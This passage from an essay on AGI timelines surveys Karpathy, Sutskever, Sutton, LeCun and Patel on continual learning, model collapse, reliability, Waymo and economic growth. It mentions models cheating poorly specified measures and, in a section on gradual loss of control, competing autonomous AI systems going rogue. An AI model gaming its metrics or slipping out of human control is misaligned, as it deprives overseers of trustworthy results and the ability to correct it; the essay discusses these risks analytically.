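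The best evidence that judges can improve comes from *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek published in November 2025. They wanted to train a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary prose, where a correct final line doesn't show that the argument is sound. So they trained a judge to find flaws in proofs, and another model to check that the flaws were real so that the judge wasn't rewarded for inventing them. As the prover improved, they ran the judge many times on the prover's newest and hardest proofs and used the results to train the judge again. The system reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously hard competition for North American undergraduates.

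A judge that accepted gibberish could hardly have produced that result. But mathematics is especially well suited to this method, because experts nearly always agree on whether a step follows. They agree much less about whether a business plan is sensible, and training a second model to check the judge's criticisms doesn't help if nobody can tell which criticisms are right.

### Why a model can't simply teach itself

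When a model trains on a book, it predicts the next token. Karpathy said that people instead use a book as a set of prompts for thinking, or for arguing with friends at a book club. He would like pretraining to include a stage in which the model thinks about the material and reconciles it with what it has already learned.

The obvious way to do this is to have the model write down its reflections and train on them. Karpathy expects this training to make the model worse if it goes on for long, because the model's output is "silently collapsed". He said ChatGPT has about three jokes. If you ask a model ten times to reflect on the same chapter, each answer looks reasonable, but they are all more or less the same.

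This gets worse with repetition. Suppose each reflection a model writes has a 1% chance of containing a certain unusual thought. If it writes 100 reflections, there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none of them contains it. In that case, a new model trained only on those reflections will probably never produce the thought, and neither will its successors. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues observed this kind of decay in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), when they trained a small language model on its own output over several generations. But the same year, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues reported in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that adding the generated text to the original human data, instead of replacing that data, stopped the decay.

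Labs can avoid the catastrophic version of the problem by keeping their human data, which they have no reason to discard. Karpathy's narrower point still holds, because ten nearly identical reflections are worth little more than one. When Patel raised the idea that the problem was fundamental, Karpathy backed away from it. He thought labs could reward variety as long as they stopped the model from drifting into rare words or a language of its own. He suspected that they hadn't tried very hard because most customers want only one good answer.

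*Verbalized Sampling*, a paper by Zhang, Yu and colleagues published the same month as the interview, gave this some support. The researchers asked a model for several jokes, each with an estimate of its probability, instead of just one joke. In creative writing, this method roughly doubled the variety of the answers at best. Much of the missing variety must therefore still be in the weights. The researchers attribute the loss to the later stages of training, in which human raters tend to prefer familiar text.

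Self-generated problems have worked better than self-generated reflections, at least when something outside the model checks the answers. In *Absolute Zero*, published in May 2025, Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one model both invent programming puzzles and solve them. Some puzzles gave a program and its input and asked for the output, while others hid the program and asked the solver to reconstruct it. Ordinary software checked the answers by running the code. The model received no reward for inventing puzzles that it always or never solved, and the most for ones it solved only occasionally, which kept the puzzles just beyond what it could reliably solve. On a combination of maths and coding tests, the trained model scored higher than comparable models that had learned from tens of thousands of human-chosen examples. It started from a pretrained network, so it still depended on human writing.

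There is also evidence that RL narrows a model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) compared models before and after RL. The RL-trained models did better with one try at each problem, but the base models solved more problems in total when given enough tries. This suggests that RL had mostly made good solutions more frequent at the cost of rarer ones. A month later, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA reported in *ProRL* that longer training on a wider range of tasks let a model solve some problems that it had never solved before, however many tries it was given. The narrowing therefore seems to depend on how the training is done, and it may be a smaller obstacle than Karpathy feared.

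### The cognitive core

Karpathy thinks models remember too much. A model trained once or twice on a string of random characters may be able to recite all of it, which no person could do after a single reading. He regards people's poor memory as an advantage because it forces them to look for patterns. He suspects that models rely on remembered text when they should be reasoning, and he blamed this for the agents' trouble with nanochat.

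He would therefore like to remove most of the knowledge and keep what he calls the cognitive core, the general procedures for solving problems, planning and experimenting. Such a model would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up. He guessed that a billion weights could be enough, compared with about a trillion in the best models of the time, and that in 20 years people could have a very productive conversation with a model that small.

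Karpathy said that a random document from a lab's pretraining set is usually garbage, such as stock tickers, and nothing like an article in *The Wall Street Journal*. He argued that models have to be enormous partly because they are compressing all of it. He suggested using today's models to pick out the parts of the data that teach thinking, and then training a much smaller model on them.

Patel objected that a billion weights might be far too many. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with 20 billion, was already much better than the original GPT-4, which by his account had over a trillion. If models could shrink that much in two years, he saw no reason for them to stop at a billion in ten. Karpathy replied that a billion was already a contrarian figure. He thought a core should retain some basic knowledge, since nobody can think properly while looking up every other word.

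The shrinking of models suggests that ability requires fewer parameters than people assumed, but it doesn't show that reasoning can be separated from memory, as the proposal requires. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tested something close to this in late 2025, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They identified components of a model's weights that it used for reciting memorised text and removed them. The edited models recited far less but could still reason logically and answer questions about a text they were given. However, they got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, so some of what we would call thinking apparently relies on the same components as memorisation. The experiment also didn't show that forgetting makes a model better at unfamiliar problems, the benefit Karpathy hoped for.

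The cognitive core is the least finished of his proposals. The case that it affects timelines is also the weakest, because a lab that can afford to run a model with a trillion weights doesn't need to wait until a billion are enough.

### Learning on the job

The lack of continual learning is a more serious objection. Karpathy compared a session with a model to a person's waking day. Both build up a store of recent events, but the person's brain moves some of this into lasting memory during sleep, while the model starts the next session with nothing. He imagined an equivalent of sleep in which a model would go over what had happened, generate practice material from it and use that to adjust a small subset of its weights, perhaps a different subset for each user.

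Patel used Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights to compare how much a model can store per token from training with how much it stores per token when reading a text. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 1.12 trillion bits. Meta trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, so the weights have room for about 0.07 bits per token. When the finished model reads a text, it stores intermediate results for each token to use in processing later ones. These come to 2,048 numbers in each of 80 layers, at two bytes per number, or about 320 kilobytes per token, which is some 35 million times as much. Karpathy "kind of" agreed that this was relevant.

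The comparison is about storage, though, which is a poor measure of learning. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a token alone can carry at most 17 bits, and most of the 320 kilobytes must be elaboration. The figure for pretraining is also too high. In May 2025 Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight, which would reduce 0.07 bits to less than 0.02. The comparison does explain why keeping a session open forever can't solve the problem. At 320 kilobytes per token, a text the length of a novel takes up around 42 gigabytes.

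One alternative is to have the model keep notes. Karpathy mentioned a Google paper he called "the memory bank paper or something", probably *ReasoningBank*, by Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, from September 2025. In their system, an agent reviews each task after finishing it, writes down general lessons from its successes and failures, and looks up the relevant ones when a similar task comes along. This made agents more successful at using websites and fixing software. Because the weights never change, the method works best for things that can be put into words, such as a client's dislike of exclamation marks. Notes can't give the agent a feel for the client's style.

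Other researchers do change the weights. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, by Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (December 2025), describes a model that keeps training while it reads. It predicts each token of the document and adjusts some of its weights accordingly, which compresses the document into the network. With three billion weights, the model made as good use of long texts as the usual method of storing everything, and ran 2.7 times faster on 128,000 tokens. But it was much worse at finding a particular detail in a long text, which is roughly the trade-off Karpathy described between hazy recollection and working memory.

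*Self-Adapting Language Models*, published by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues in June 2025, came closest to his book club. Their model reads a passage, writes out some of its implications and trains on what it has written. RL rewards notes that lead to correct answers when the model can no longer see the passage. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone and 47% after training with its own notes, slightly better than with notes from GPT-4.1, a far more capable model. But when it trained on one passage after another, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites weights that older knowledge depended on, and it has held back continual learning for decades.

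In September 2025 Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal reported in *RL's Razor* that models forget less when they learn a new task by RL than when they learn it by copying examples. RL works with answers that the model was already fairly likely to give, so it can reach the same skill with a smaller change to the model's behaviour. RL may therefore help to close one of the gaps Karpathy complained about, although he called the method terrible.

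Of all the gaps Karpathy listed, this one has closed the least. Research prototypes can learn during use, but only on a small scale and with side effects. In late August 2026, Globes still described fixed weights as the most important limitation of even the smartest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It is less clear how much this limits what the models can do. Karpathy said in October 2026 that agents inside the labs were working together for weeks on huge software projects, so notes and long contexts must compensate for fixed weights more than he expected a year earlier.

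### Sutskever on generalisation

Sutskever began by asking why models did very well on difficult tests yet seemed to have a far smaller economic effect than their scores implied. He gave the example of a coding model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, apologises when the user points this out, and then brings back the first.

Sutskever suspected that the companies were unintentionally training for the tests. Pretraining used all the available text, so nobody had to choose what to include, but for RL someone has to choose the tasks. People who want good scores on launch day are likely to pick tasks that resemble the tests. This would do no harm if practice in one area improved everything else, but Sutskever claimed that it doesn't, because models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

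To illustrate this, Sutskever described two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, since companies collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more. Patel suggested that pretraining might already give the model its 10,000 hours of practice. Sutskever answered that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but understands it more deeply and doesn't make the same kinds of mistakes.

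Sutskever accepts that evolution gave the teenager the equivalent of pretraining for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But he says maths and programming are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. If people learn even these quickly and reliably, he argues, they must have a better learning method, which engineers could in principle discover.

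This argument is good but not conclusive. People invented mathematics and programming languages, and presumably shaped them to suit abilities they already had. A student who learns to program in 100 hours also brings 18 years of experience with language, objects and plans. Sutskever himself said that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, in which case a better method wouldn't be enough. He also said he had opinions about the missing principle but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them, so nobody outside his company can check the most important part of his case.

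From this he concluded that research now mattered more than scale. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could count on better results from more data and larger networks. The supply of text is finite, though, and he didn't believe that 100 times the scale would transform everything. Good ideas had also needed little compute to test. The AlexNet team used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

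He told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", which many people took as a prediction that progress would stop. Three days after the interview he corrected this, writing, according to The Decoder (2025), that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling but that "something important" would still be missing. The correction has held up better than the original phrase. Within weeks, Karpathy noticed a sudden improvement in coding agents, which presumably came from those same methods.

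Sutskever's forecast, "I think like 5 to 20" years, was for a system that can learn as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result. It would not know how to do every job at first. He pictured a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who goes on to become a programmer or a doctor, and he pointed out that a human being doesn't meet the usual definition of AGI.

He has said very little since. In July 2026 his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), announced an investment from NVIDIA and access to chips that would increase its computing power tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," he said in the statement from NVIDIA (2026). According to the statement, SSI had given NVIDIA a rare look at the research before it invested. The expansion is consistent with what he told Patel. He had always said that the best system would need a lot of computing power, and denied only that a new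 idea needs it at the start.

A month later, Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said SSI would launch its first model within days. Globes reported talk that this model could update its weights while reading a document, which would be continual learning of the kind Karpathy wanted. The launch didn't happen. The forecasting company FutureSearch noted in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* that SSI had released no model, product or paper in more than two years, and gave it an 8% chance of showing anything in 2026. NVIDIA's investment is some evidence that the research is promising, since its engineers have seen the research and nobody else outside SSI has. But NVIDIA also sells the chips, so it may have had a commercial reason to invest.

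### Sutton, Silver and Tworek

Richard Sutton helped found the field of reinforcement learning, co-wrote its standard textbook and worked at DeepMind until 2023. He objects even to the phrase "continual learning". In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that all learning is continual and that nobody would have needed the adjective before the current "AI craziness". He and Javed, his former student, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience instead of from people.

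Their argument rests on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulation of it. On this view, whatever an agent has learned is only an approximation that it must keep correcting as circumstances change, so a model with fixed weights starts going out of date the day its training ends. Sutton says language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

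Sequoia Capital also reports Sutton's view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his group in Alberta. The published evidence is mainly about a different problem. In 2024 Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that a standard network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new. When they trained it on thousands of image-sorting tasks in a row, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler kind of model. Continual backprop prevents this by regularly resetting a few of the network's least useful units. Sutton's plan requires a network that can keep learning, but that ability doesn't by itself stop the network from forgetting what it learned before.

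David Silver led the work at DeepMind on AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In April 2025 he and Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI is running out of useful human data and should learn mainly by acting and observing the results. They want agents that learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, with rewards that come from the world instead of a human rater's opinion. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. Their best evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, which started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. Silver left DeepMind in early 2026 and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to pursue this approach.

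Jerry Tworek worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, which made RL central to the industry. In a January 2026 interview, he said that models have no good way to update what they know after a failure, so users quickly lose hope when a model gets stuck. He left OpenAI the same month, writing that he wanted to explore kinds of research that were hard to do there. His new company is called Core Automation.

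These researchers agree that models should go on learning after training but disagree about how. Karpathy wants models to generate their own study material, while Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Silver wants far more reinforcement learning. Karpathy doubts that people use it at all for intellectual work, and thinks they use it mostly for simple physical skills such as throwing a ball through a hoop.

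The deepest disagreement is about whether to start from a language model. Sutton wants a machine to learn from scratch, as an animal does. Karpathy replied that animals don't learn from scratch, because a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, an ability that must come from evolution and not from trial and error. He calls pretraining on the internet a "crappy evolution", the only practical substitute because engineers can't repeat the real one. Patel objected that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must have passed on mainly a way of learning, not a body of knowledge. Karpathy largely agreed, but said he was trying to build something useful, not an animal. Results so far favour Karpathy's position. SEAL, *Absolute Zero* and the DeepSeek prover all began with a pretrained language model, and even AlphaProof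 began with human proofs.

### From a missing method to a date

These criticisms of current training don't establish when the missing methods will arrive. Silver and Sutton wrote that existing technology was already a sufficient foundation for agents that learn from experience, and they expected rapid progress towards superhuman ones. Sutskever's forecast range begins in 2030. All three are sceptical of current training methods but optimistic about their replacement, so citing them in support of a late date misreads them.

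Karpathy is the exception, and two of his remarks suggest how the complaint could lead to his estimate of a decade. He thought that the field needed "three or four or five more" major updates to its training algorithms. He also said that the last update before RL, in which text predictors became assistants by learning to imitate human answers, took two to three years of work. If the updates come one after another at that pace, they will take between six and 15 years. The middle of that range is close to his estimate, though Karpathy never did this calculation himself.

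The calculation assumes that each update has to wait for the one before. But several of the prototypes described above appeared within a year of one another, from different groups working on different gaps. Karpathy asked for someone to make such ideas work at the scale of a leading lab and across every kind of task, and the prototypes are still far from that. He also warned that the labs are so secretive that outsiders might not know if someone had succeeded.

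## Reliability, adoption and economic growth

Karpathy would probably have expected a long wait even if someone had already fixed the training methods. He spent five years at Tesla trying to make a car that usually drove well do so almost every time, and he told Patel in October 2025 that many of his intuitions came from that work. He expected the rest of the economy to absorb AI slowly too, with growth staying at about 2% a year even after AGI.

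### The march of nines

Around 2014, a friend who worked at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, took Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. But one perfect ride is weak evidence of reliability, since even a car that failed on one trip in ten would usually give a perfect ride. Carnegie Mellon University had already demonstrated a self-driving truck in 1986.

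Karpathy calls what comes after the demonstration a march of nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. In his experience, every nine takes the same amount of work. The step from 90% to 99% eliminates nine failures in every 100 attempts, while the step from 99.9% to 99.99% eliminates only nine in every 10,000 and costs just as much. If f is the failure rate and c is the work needed per nine, then

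work = c × log₁₀(1/f)

so each tenfold cut in failures adds the same amount, c.

Karpathy thought his team had got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years, or 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine. Going from 90% to 99.999% means adding four nines, which would take roughly seven to ten years at that rate. Karpathy didn't do this calculation himself, but the result is close to the decade he forecast. Five nines is also a reasonable target for a car. Patel said that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles. Passenger trips in Waymo's California service average 4.25 miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so a driver that good would make a mistake on about one trip in 94,000, close to the one in 100,000 that five nines allows.

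However, the answer depends heavily on the reliability target. Going from a 90% demonstration to a product that needs only 99.9% means adding two nines, which would take three to five years at this pace. The pace is also based on one person's uncertain memory of one project. Later nines could well be harder. Engineers usually have to see a failure before they can fix it, and a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much driving to find, so the time per nine can stay constant only if the amount of testing keeps growing.

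### Where nines come cheaper

An agent can often retry a failed task, whereas a car can't undo a collision. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts, its failures are independent of one another, and a test reveals each one. Allowing up to five attempts raises its success rate to 99.999%, a gain of four nines, for about 11% more computing on average. Real failures are rarely independent, however. The agents that Karpathy tried on nanochat kept making the same mistake. If a model fails the same 2% of tasks every time, retries can't raise its success rate above 98%.

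Even when a model can't fix its failures, detecting them may be enough. If a check catches 99 of every 100 bad results and a person deals with those, a system that fails 10% of the time lets through one bad result per 1,000 outputs. Karpathy expects companies to do something like this, and pictured call centres where AI handles 80% of the volume and people take the other 20% while supervising teams of five AIs. Calls suit this arrangement because they are short, similar and purely digital. He would still wait a year or two before drawing conclusions, in case the companies had to rehire.

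He contrasted call centres with radiology. Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that computers would replace radiologists. Computers did become very good at reading scans, but radiologists also deal with patients and do other messy work, and their numbers have grown. Patel suggested that when AI does 99% of a job, everything else has to wait for the people who do the last 1%, so their wages might rise until the automation is complete and then collapse.

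Some work needs few nines to begin with. Karpathy made an exception for "vibe coding", in which people let a model write a program and pay little attention to the code. Long jobs push the other way. If an agent can't repair its own mistakes, a job of 1,000 steps needs about three more nines per step than a job of one step to be equally dependable. (LeCun bases an argument against language models on this kind of compounding.)

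The arithmetic also assumes that people do the work of adding nines. If AI did more of it each time, so that each nine took half as long as the one before, the four nines would take three to five years instead of seven to ten. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects an acceleration of this kind and superintelligence by 2030. He argues that AI research has many measures that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He thinks that once AI is good at improving results on those measures, a single year could bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

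In the same discussion, though, he said that current AIs were worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics but couldn't be his video editor. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objected that most of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. If she is right, AI will gain nines of reliability quickly in work that is easy to score and much more slowly in video editing.

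### How far the comparison with driving holds

Patel doubted that automating office work would take as long as developing self-driving cars. Much of that time, he said, went into perception and into giving the car enough common sense to cope with something unfamiliar, such as a person waving it down the road. Language models and models that process images already have some of this. Using AI in a new field might therefore be like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which he called "hard but not like a 10-year-long task". Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this the models provided without further work, because they still made many mistakes.

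Patel also pointed out that someone has to build each additional robotaxi, while another copy of a model costs very little to run. Karpathy agreed and said bits were "a million times easier" than anything physical. This is a large concession, because his ten-year forecast was mainly about digital work.

Karpathy's best counterargument was that errors in serious software can be just as harmful as the driving mistakes often blamed for self-driving's slow progress. One error could leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. Patel added that a human driver goes seven years between mistakes, but an agent that writes code constantly would do the equivalent amount of work in far less time. This is a good reason to distrust agents that release code without review, but a weaker reason to expect slow adoption where programmers can test the code first, which isn't possible for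 a car already in traffic.

Karpathy also rejected the idea that self-driving had taken a decade, because it wasn't finished. He said Waymo had very few cars, that they weren't economical, and that because remote operators were helping them, "we haven't actually removed the person". He admitted he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system. He expected Tesla's cheaper approach, which he had helped to develop, to spread more widely in the end.

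A year later, Waymo was much larger. According to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, it had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf still considered it the clear American leader. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in September. That month, Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone, 50% more than a year earlier.

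Waymo now takes months to launch in a new city. In October it opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, where it had carried its first passengers earlier in the year (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). This supports Patel's point about moving a working system to a new place. But Waymo took more than a decade after the Palo Alto ride to reach this stage, and Patel and Karpathy disagree about whether AI agents have reached the equivalent stage.

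Waymo's remote staff help its cars but don't drive them. Hubbard counted 161,824 occasions in the third quarter of 2026 when they helped a car in California, or about one every 200 miles. That rate hadn't improved since the previous quarter, but collisions, counting any contact, however minor, fell from about ten per million miles to six.

How many nines Waymo has depends heavily on which of these two figures is used. On a trip of average length, the chance of any collision is about one in 39,000, which is between four and five nines. The chance that the car needs remote help is about one in 50, which is less than two nines. Passengers care mainly about the collision rate, while the rate of remote help matters more to a company that wants to save on staff.

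Waymo's costs also remain a problem, as Karpathy expected. Its cars drove nearly 48% of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41% in the second, although some of those miles may have been preparation for new territory.

Unusual situations also continue to cause trouble. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the cars created traffic jams in the city on 4 July and had malfunctioned during a power cut. In November, federal regulators were investigating whether a software update had stopped the cars from illegally passing stopped school buses, after reports that they were still doing so. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) put the number of vehicles involved at nearly 2,900. School buses are common, so this kind of failure suggests that Karpathy was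 right to expect years of patching. He will consider the job finished when people no longer need a driving licence, which is still a long way off.

### Will AI change the growth rate?

Karpathy looked for signs of AI, computers and mobile phones in the figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, and found none. He said technologies spread and improve so gradually that their effects average out into the same exponential curve. The first iPhone, for example, didn't have an App Store. He expected AI to follow the same pattern. When Patel asked whether AI would merely keep growth at 2%, as the internet had, Karpathy said yes.

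The 2% figure needs a definition, because it is closer to the growth in US output per person than to the growth in total output. Total output has grown by an average of 3.1% a year since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

Patel expects AGI to break the pattern because it would be labour itself, not just a tool that makes labour more productive. In the formula economists usually start from, output depends on labour, capital and productivity, and 1% more labour raises output by roughly 0.6% to 0.7%. If companies could copy AI workers easily enough to expand the effective workforce by 20% a year, output would grow by about 12% a year even without new inventions. Patel also expects AI workers to find their own uses, as he says talented immigrants do, without waiting for someone to work out how to fit them into the economy. Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew by more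 than 10% a year for decades when they had plenty of capable people and little capital.

Karpathy answered that computers also did human labour. He said "computer" was once a job title, and machines took over that work without changing the growth rate. He thought Patel was imagining "God in a box", a complete human mind that suddenly becomes available for any task, whereas real systems would do some things and fail at others. Patel's best reply was that growth rose from about 0.2% to 2% a year in the Industrial Revolution without any single decisive invention. An economy doubles in about 350 years at 0.2% growth, in 35 years at 2%, and in less than four years at the 20% that Patel considers possible. Karpathy was suspicious of records from before the Industrial Revolution, but said he had no strong opinion and was "pretty willing to be convinced".

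Karpathy guesses that people could do 10% to 20% of the economy's work from home, which suggests an answer between the two. If AI took over all of that work in ten years, and the people it displaced were just as productive in the remaining jobs, total output would rise by 10% to 20%. That would add roughly one to two percentage points to growth in each of those years, which is far below Patel's 20% a year but would be easy to see in the statistics. The estimate leaves out robots and new inventions, which Patel is counting on, and Karpathy could reply that AI would need much longer than ten years to take over the work.

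History doesn't fully support Karpathy's claim about computers either, because they probably did show up in the growth figures, though decades late and for less than ten years. Timothy Lee, who broadly agrees with Karpathy, recounts the history in the newsletter Understanding AI. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Three years later, Paul David explained why such delays are normal. Electric motors went on sale in the 1880s but weren't common in factories until the 1920s, because owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam-driven shaft. From 1997 to 2004, the US had a productivity boom, just as many companies finished building computers into their work. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, describes that boom as driven by information technology but temporary.

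Like Karpathy, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI's effects will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) makes an exception for developments that would break the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. Karpathy makes no such exception and regards automated AI research as a continuation of compilers and search engines, which also helped engineers build the next generation of tools.

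### What the 2026 figures can settle

Quarterly American GDP figures fluctuate and are revised too much to show a small change in the trend, although growth in late 2026 seems at first to favour Patel. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The Bureau's estimate a month earlier was 3.4%, and quarterly growth had been as low as 0.1% in early 2025, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Output per hour worked is a better guide to the effect of technology, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports an ordinary increase for the year to the third quarter.

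So far, AI has affected growth mainly through companies' spending on it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large economic model to estimate what would have happened without the data-centre boom, and found that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres had risen 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American output. Higher interest rates also held back other investment, such as housing. Including the stock market gains that came with the boom raised the estimate to about 0.6%. That 0.6% is a one-off increase in the level of GDP since mid-2024, equivalent to roughly a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year.

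Furman deliberately left out gains from people using AI at work, which he thinks have begun but are still small. He stresses that his estimate comes from just one model. Economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar view of productivity in research done mostly in June. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth had probably started before generative AI spread. They still thought large and lasting effects were likely.

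None of this decides between Karpathy and Patel, who disagree about what happens after AGI exists and would both have predicted modest effects from the AI of 2026. The data-centre building boom will also make growth over the next few years harder to interpret. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) projects that spending will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would be a larger share than in the railway or telecoms booms. Spending on that scale could raise growth even if the data centres turned out to be of little use. Karpathy mentioned the overbuilding of railways and telecoms, but thought people would find uses for all the computing power.

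His own prediction is also hard to refute. If growth stays at 2%, he can say that AI kept it there, and nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. The clearest evidence against him would be several years of growth at 5% or more, with productivity rising just as fast. Patel would look wrong if companies could hire any number of digital workers as capable as people and growth still hadn't risen a decade later.

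### A gradual loss of control

Karpathy expects life with superintelligence to be "extremely foreign", whatever happens to GDP. He thinks people will most likely lose their understanding and control of what is going on gradually, as they add AI systems to one part of society after another and fewer and fewer people know how it all works.

Patel objected that understanding and control are different, since a US president has enormous power without understanding most of what the government does. Karpathy accepted the distinction but still expected people to lose both. He imagined many competing, increasingly autonomous systems, some of which go rogue while others fight them off, and admitted that this was close to science fiction.

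In his account, the danger comes more from competition than from any one system being cleverer than people. Each AI might do what its owner wants while society as a whole loses control of the results. Financial markets already work a little like this, since a bank can switch off its own trading program but can't stop a crash caused by thousands of them. His argument doesn't depend on AGI arriving by 2027 or on a sudden leap. Gradual change may even be harder to resist, because there is no obvious moment to object.

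Karpathy said his big personal fear was that progress would leave humanity on the sidelines, as in the film *WALL-E*, where machines look after people who have grown helpless. He gave this as his reason for working on education instead of at a frontier lab, though he joined one seven months later.

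## LeCun's case against large language models

LeCun thinks language models have a reliability problem that years of patching won't fix. He has argued this since about 2023, along with three other points: that text holds too little information about the world, that methods which work on text fail on messier data such as video, and that a system can't plan if it can't predict the results of its actions. He began making these arguments while he worked at Meta, which was building its own language models, so they are hard to dismiss as advertising for the company he now runs. But the models have changed more than his arguments have, and they now routinely do some of what he said they couldn't.

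### Compounding errors

LeCun set out the reliability argument in a 2023 Twitter thread, which the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. It concerns autoregressive models, meaning those that write one token after another. He let e be the chance that any given token leaves the "tree" of correct answers. If e is the same for every token and doesn't depend on what came before, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

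P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate e of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens, about a paragraph, is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens is correct 0.004% of the time. Better training only delays this decline. The chance of a correct answer falls to one half after about 0.69/e tokens, which is 69 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a March 2024 lecture at Harvard, LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

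The algebra is right, so the argument depends on its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three: the error rate is constant, errors are independent of one another, and the model can never recover from one. LeCun acknowledged the second in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, calling independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. By September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slides for a seminar at New York University (NYU) included the words "assuming independence of errors", but the conclusion on the slide was unchanged.

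LeCun's argument depends most on the assumption that a model can't recover from an error. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and, once wrong, a 10% chance at each token of getting back on track. In the long run it will be on track about 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01) = 91% of the time, whether it writes 1,000 tokens or a million.

LeCun could reply that a mistake the model can still repair doesn't take it outside the tree of correct answers, so e should count only fatal mistakes. The formula would then hold, but the argument would still fail, because if a model can write "that's wrong" and start again, hardly any token before its final answer is fatal, and there is no reason to think e is anywhere near 1%.

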